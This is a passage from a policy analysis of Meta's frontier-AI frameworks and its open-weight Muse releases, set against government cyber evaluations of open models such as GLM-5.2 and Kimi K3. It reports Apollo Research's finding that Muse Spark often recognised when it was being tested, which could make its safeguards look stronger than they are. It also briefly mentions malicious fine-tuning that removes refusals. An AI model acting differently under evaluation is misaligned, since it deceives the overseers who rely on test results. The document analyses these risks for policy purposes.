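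February was also when OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Neither institute tested GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's definition of High, so the link is indirect. However, AISI made no special effort to elicit the models' full capabilities and thinks it slightly underestimated the open ones. They were also cheap to run. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6, so an attacker could afford more attempts.

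GLM-5.2 did less well on that long attack, a 32-step intrusion into a simulated company network that AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. A month later, the two institutes tested Kimi K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model's developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights by 27 July. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The institutes judged it "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it access to the network.

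The evidence on biology is less clear. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but it did not check whether the answers were accurate. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking results. General ability is a rough indicator, and CAISI rates GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released five months after it began treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The best open models are probably no longer far below High, but finding out would take the kind of fine-tuning and testing that OpenAI did on gpt-oss.

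## When would Meta withhold weights, and what has it done?

Meta's original policy, the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, committed it to withholding any model that would significantly help someone carry out one of a short list of catastrophic attacks, unless it could first reduce the risk. In April 2026 Meta replaced that policy with a more detailed one and released a new model, Muse Spark, without publishing its weights. Tests of the model without safeguards had not ruled out high risk in chemistry and biology. Six months later Meta published the weights of an updated version. Meta said this version met its thresholds for release but did not explain how in the announcement.

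### The February 2025 framework

Meta (2025) began with the outcomes it wants to prevent. In cybersecurity, these are a fully automated break-in at a large, well-protected company, the automated discovery and exploitation of serious unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them, and scams that cause widespread economic damage. In chemistry and biology, they are people of low or moderate skill acquiring known medium-impact weapons, and skilled groups acquiring high-impact biological weapons, whether new or equivalent to known agents. The chemical and biological outcomes cover more than OpenAI's High level in biology, which includes only help to novices.

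Meta wrote at least one threat scenario for each outcome, describing an attacker and an essential part of the attack. In one, small groups with limited skill learn to carry out complex laboratory procedures reliably. Meta then lists abilities a model would need in order to help, such as reproducing a complete procedure or interpreting images from an experiment. Testers first check whether the model has those abilities. If it does, they run further tests, which may include comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

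Meta then assigns the model a risk level. A moderate-risk model would not give significant uplift towards any threat scenario, and Meta can release it. A high-risk model would give significant uplift but would not make any scenario possible by itself. Meta limits access to a core research team and does not release the model until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. A critical-risk model would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario in a way Meta can't mitigate, so Meta stops developing it and restricts access to a few experts.

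Meta defines "uniquely enable" to mean that the scenario would not occur without this particular model. On a strict reading, a model could never be rated critical if a rival's model would enable the scenario equally well. The high level also depends on what else is available, because the comparison group in Meta's uplift studies can use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Both levels are therefore based partly on marginal risk, so a series of releases could become dangerous in small steps even if each one was rated moderate.

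A critical rating can also be temporary. A threat scenario covers only part of the route to a catastrophe, so an attacker may still face other obstacles even if a model makes the scenario possible. If Meta finds such an obstacle, it adds a new scenario to the framework and tests the model again, and the model's rating can drop to high. The logic is sound, but the process lets Meta revise the standard after a model has failed it.

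### Weaknesses of the first framework

Meta set no numerical thresholds because it judged that existing evaluation methods could not measure uplift precisely. Instead, experts discuss the evidence and senior managers approve the final assessment. Meta is right that it is hard to convert a test score into a number of extra attacks. But without any numbers, outsiders can't tell whether Meta has applied the same standard to two models, or how close a model came to being withheld. OpenAI at least says it has numerical thresholds for biology, though it keeps them private.

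The framework deals only with misuse, so it has no threshold for an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Meta argued that it should focus on the most urgent outcomes and not spread its effort across theoretical risks that its models might never pose. It did mention that a deceptive model could make test results unreliable. The lack of such a threshold probably matters less to a decision about publishing weights than the framework's treatment of hacking and safeguards, since misuse is the risk that publication most obviously increases.

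Meta's main hacking scenario is very hard to meet. The AI must carry out a complete attack, unaided, on a fully patched company network with state-of-the-art protection, either quickly or for much less than criminals charge for such services. Many real networks are easier to attack, so a model such as Kimi K3 could do a lot of damage to small, weakly defended companies without coming close to meeting that scenario. Meta could still withhold a model that gave significant uplift towards the harder attack. Meta said that basing thresholds on outcomes would keep it from overstating a model's risk merely because the model had a worrying ability.

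The safeguards are the weakest part for open models. Meta gives four examples:

- fine-tuning
- filters and procedures for responding to misuse
- sanctions screening and blocking access from certain places
- staged release, to give the outside world time to prepare

Attackers can undo the fine-tuning and switch off the filters, and geographical blocks achieve little once anyone can share a copy. Staged release can give defenders time to fix vulnerable software, but it stops protecting anyone who hasn't prepared by the final stage. If a model is high risk without safeguards, Meta would have trouble using these measures to reduce the risk to moderate if it then published the weights.

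The framework also gave outsiders little way to check Meta's decisions. Meta said it planned to keep sharing information through model cards and research papers, but did not promise to publish its assessments against the framework. It published none for Llama 4, so outsiders could not know which level, if any, it had assigned. Meta may not even have thought the framework applied to Llama 4. The framework's introduction includes models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but its glossary includes only models that exceed them.

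### The April 2026 framework

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the first policy in April 2026 and fixed several of these problems. Meta added loss of control as a risk, rewrote the hacking scenarios, and promised a public preparedness report for every frontier release, open or closed. Meta said in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that the new standards applied equally to open, API-accessible, and closed models.

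| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Significant uplift towards a threat scenario; no release until the risk is moderate | Could "substantially contribute" to a scenario; release only with proven safeguards that make the risk moderate or lower |
| Critical risk | Uniquely enables a scenario and Meta can't mitigate it; development stops | Also covers models that are dangerous during development; development continues only if the risk is acceptable |
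| Target in the main hacking scenario | State-of-the-art protection | Protection typical for that type of target |
| What counts as a new danger | Impossible with existing tools | Impossible with existing tools, leaving out general-purpose AI |
| Numerical thresholds | None | Some, for hacking and refusals |
| Retraining the model to find its upper limit before publishing weights | Not promised | Promised |

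The April framework changed what counts as a new danger. Under the first framework, an attack that existing AI models already made possible might no longer have counted as new. The April framework leaves general-purpose AI out of the comparison, and its hacking scenarios likewise compare the cost of an attack with the cost when no frontier AI is available. A developer using this baseline can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous one that is already public, so the test is closer to one of absolute risk.

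Meta first tests a model's hacking ability on simple challenges, each with a single target and few defences. The model is rated moderate risk or lower if it scores below 75% in every category, where the score is its chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. This threshold is quite cautious, because if the tries are independent, a model needs only about a 13% chance on each try to reach it (1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75). A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally rated high risk until it has faced harder tests. It stays high risk if, for example, it breaks into a realistic corporate network without setting off any alarms, or produces a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software.

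Meta also promised that, when it considers releasing a model's weights, it will train the model in the dangerous subjects to estimate its maximum capability, which is essentially OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning. It also said that its tests of safeguards on open models would consider attackers who can train the model further.

That second promise fits poorly with Meta's standard for biology. Meta's example is that a model that is high risk before safeguards should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of requests in BioTIER, a test of questions relevant to biological weapons, and at least 40% under a typical set of attacks designed to get around refusals. These thresholds make some sense for a model on Meta's servers, where other filters can catch some of the unsafe answers that remain. But a model that had undergone anti-refusal training as thorough as OpenAI's would meet neither threshold.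 Taken literally, the April framework should stop Meta from publishing a model that is high risk in biology unless it has a safeguard that survives retraining.

### Keeping Muse Spark closed

Muse Spark was the first model Meta released under the new framework. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* rated the model as likely high risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards. Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for use in Meta AI, its own assistant, and kept the weights private.

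The protections Meta described in April were filtered training data, safety training, guardrails in the product and automatic monitoring of use. Only the data filtering would have been hard for an attacker to undo once the weights were public. Meta's finding that the risk was acceptable in its assistant therefore gave almost no support for releasing the weights.

According to the report, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed in any model, meaning that Muse Spark often recognised when it was being tested. The safety results could therefore make its safeguards look stronger than they are, if the model refuses more readily in tests than in ordinary use. Meta followed up with its own analysis. The model did well on other measures, and it complied with requests for help with hacking less often than any comparable model.

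In its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (June 2026), Meta reached the same conclusion about a variant. Tests without safeguards again could not rule out high chemical and biological risk. Meta again relied on several layers of protection, including refusals, and released the model within Meta AI. In July, it made an updated model available to outside developers through an API, according to the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. The API gave developers more freedom to connect the model to their own tools, but Meta still held the weights and could cut off access.

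### The return to open weights

In August Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer. According to the *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026), the model has 30 billion parameters (weights), and Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, training it to imitate that larger model. In *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta rated the model's chemical and biological risk moderate or lower. That is plausible for a small model built mainly to carry out tasks for users, since distillation usually passes on only part of the larger model's knowledge.

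Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, used the launch to call for lower American barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones, as Reuters reported in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). In *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues more broadly that a balance of power is the foundation of safety and warns against leaving AI in the hands of a few institutions. This is a serious argument against concentrating control of AI, but it is less convincing for biological weapons, because a small group can do enormous harm even if everyone else has an equally good model.

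Meta also said in August that it was preparing to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether the weights would follow, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). On 12 October it launched its strongest models to date through its own services, and it describes them in *Muse Wonder* (2026). *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. Meta's open Muse models have been smaller or older than its best one.

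### Muse Spark Open

On 15 October Meta published the promised weights as Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters and, according to Meta, can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta said it had evaluated the model under another policy, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release".

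The announcement omits most of what a reader would need to judge that statement. Meta did not give the thresholds or say whether they had changed since April. It also did not say which risk level the model had reached before safeguards, or whether anyone had trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and said that a full evaluation report would be "available soon". People therefore began downloading the weights before the full report was published, and Meta could not recall them after that. In April Meta had promised to update a preparedness report promptly when a closed model became open, but had not promised to do so before the release.

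Meta said its results showed "strong safeguards" across the categories it measured. This is weak evidence that the model is safe to publish, because Meta said almost exactly the same about the original Muse Spark, which it considered likely to be high risk without those safeguards.

The announcement is consistent with three explanations for why a later version of the same model passed. Meta may have trained this version as an attacker would and found that it still fell short of high risk. This would be the most reassuring explanation, though a little surprising, since Meta couldn't rule out high risk for the original even without such training. Meta may instead have counted refusals as a safeguard that reduced the risk to moderate, in which case the conclusion would hold only until someone removed the refusals. Or the new framework may have more permissive thresholds.

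Meta's main stated safeguard was extra safety training. According to the model card, which Lambert (2026) quotes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, this training was meant to make the model more robust against misuse when it runs without other guardrails. Meta also recommends that developers add their own guardrails, but an attacker won't follow that recommendation.

Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks Muse Spark Open is probably version 1.2 with this training added. If so, the training lowered its score by only about one point on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of general ability. Some observers had suspected that safety training had damaged Muse Spark Open, because it came out after version 1.3. The small drop suggests that Meta mostly changed the model's behaviour, not its abilities, although Meta could have removed some specialised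 biological knowledge without much effect on a general index.

Retraining the model is also fairly convenient. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced software support for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and for reinforcement learning, the main method OpenAI used to make gpt-oss more dangerous. Researchers and businesses need these tools to adapt the model to their own work, but the tools also do some of the engineering for an attacker. Retraining a model this large still takes far more hardware than running it.

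The licence requires users to accept an acceptable use policy, and companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. His main criticism is that the licence makes the model less attractive to legitimate developers, who are the most likely to obey it.

Meta could reasonably have argued that the release added little risk. Lambert places Muse Spark Open somewhat above GLM-5.2 in performance but behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese open-weight models that had been out for about two to three months. An attacker who wanted the most capable open model would probably have chosen one of those. Meta did not make this argument in its announcement, and it would not have been enough under the April framework, which leaves existing AI models out of the baseline. Comparing scores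 could also understate the effect of the release. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and performance, so Muse Spark Open may reach many people who would never have downloaded Kimi K3.
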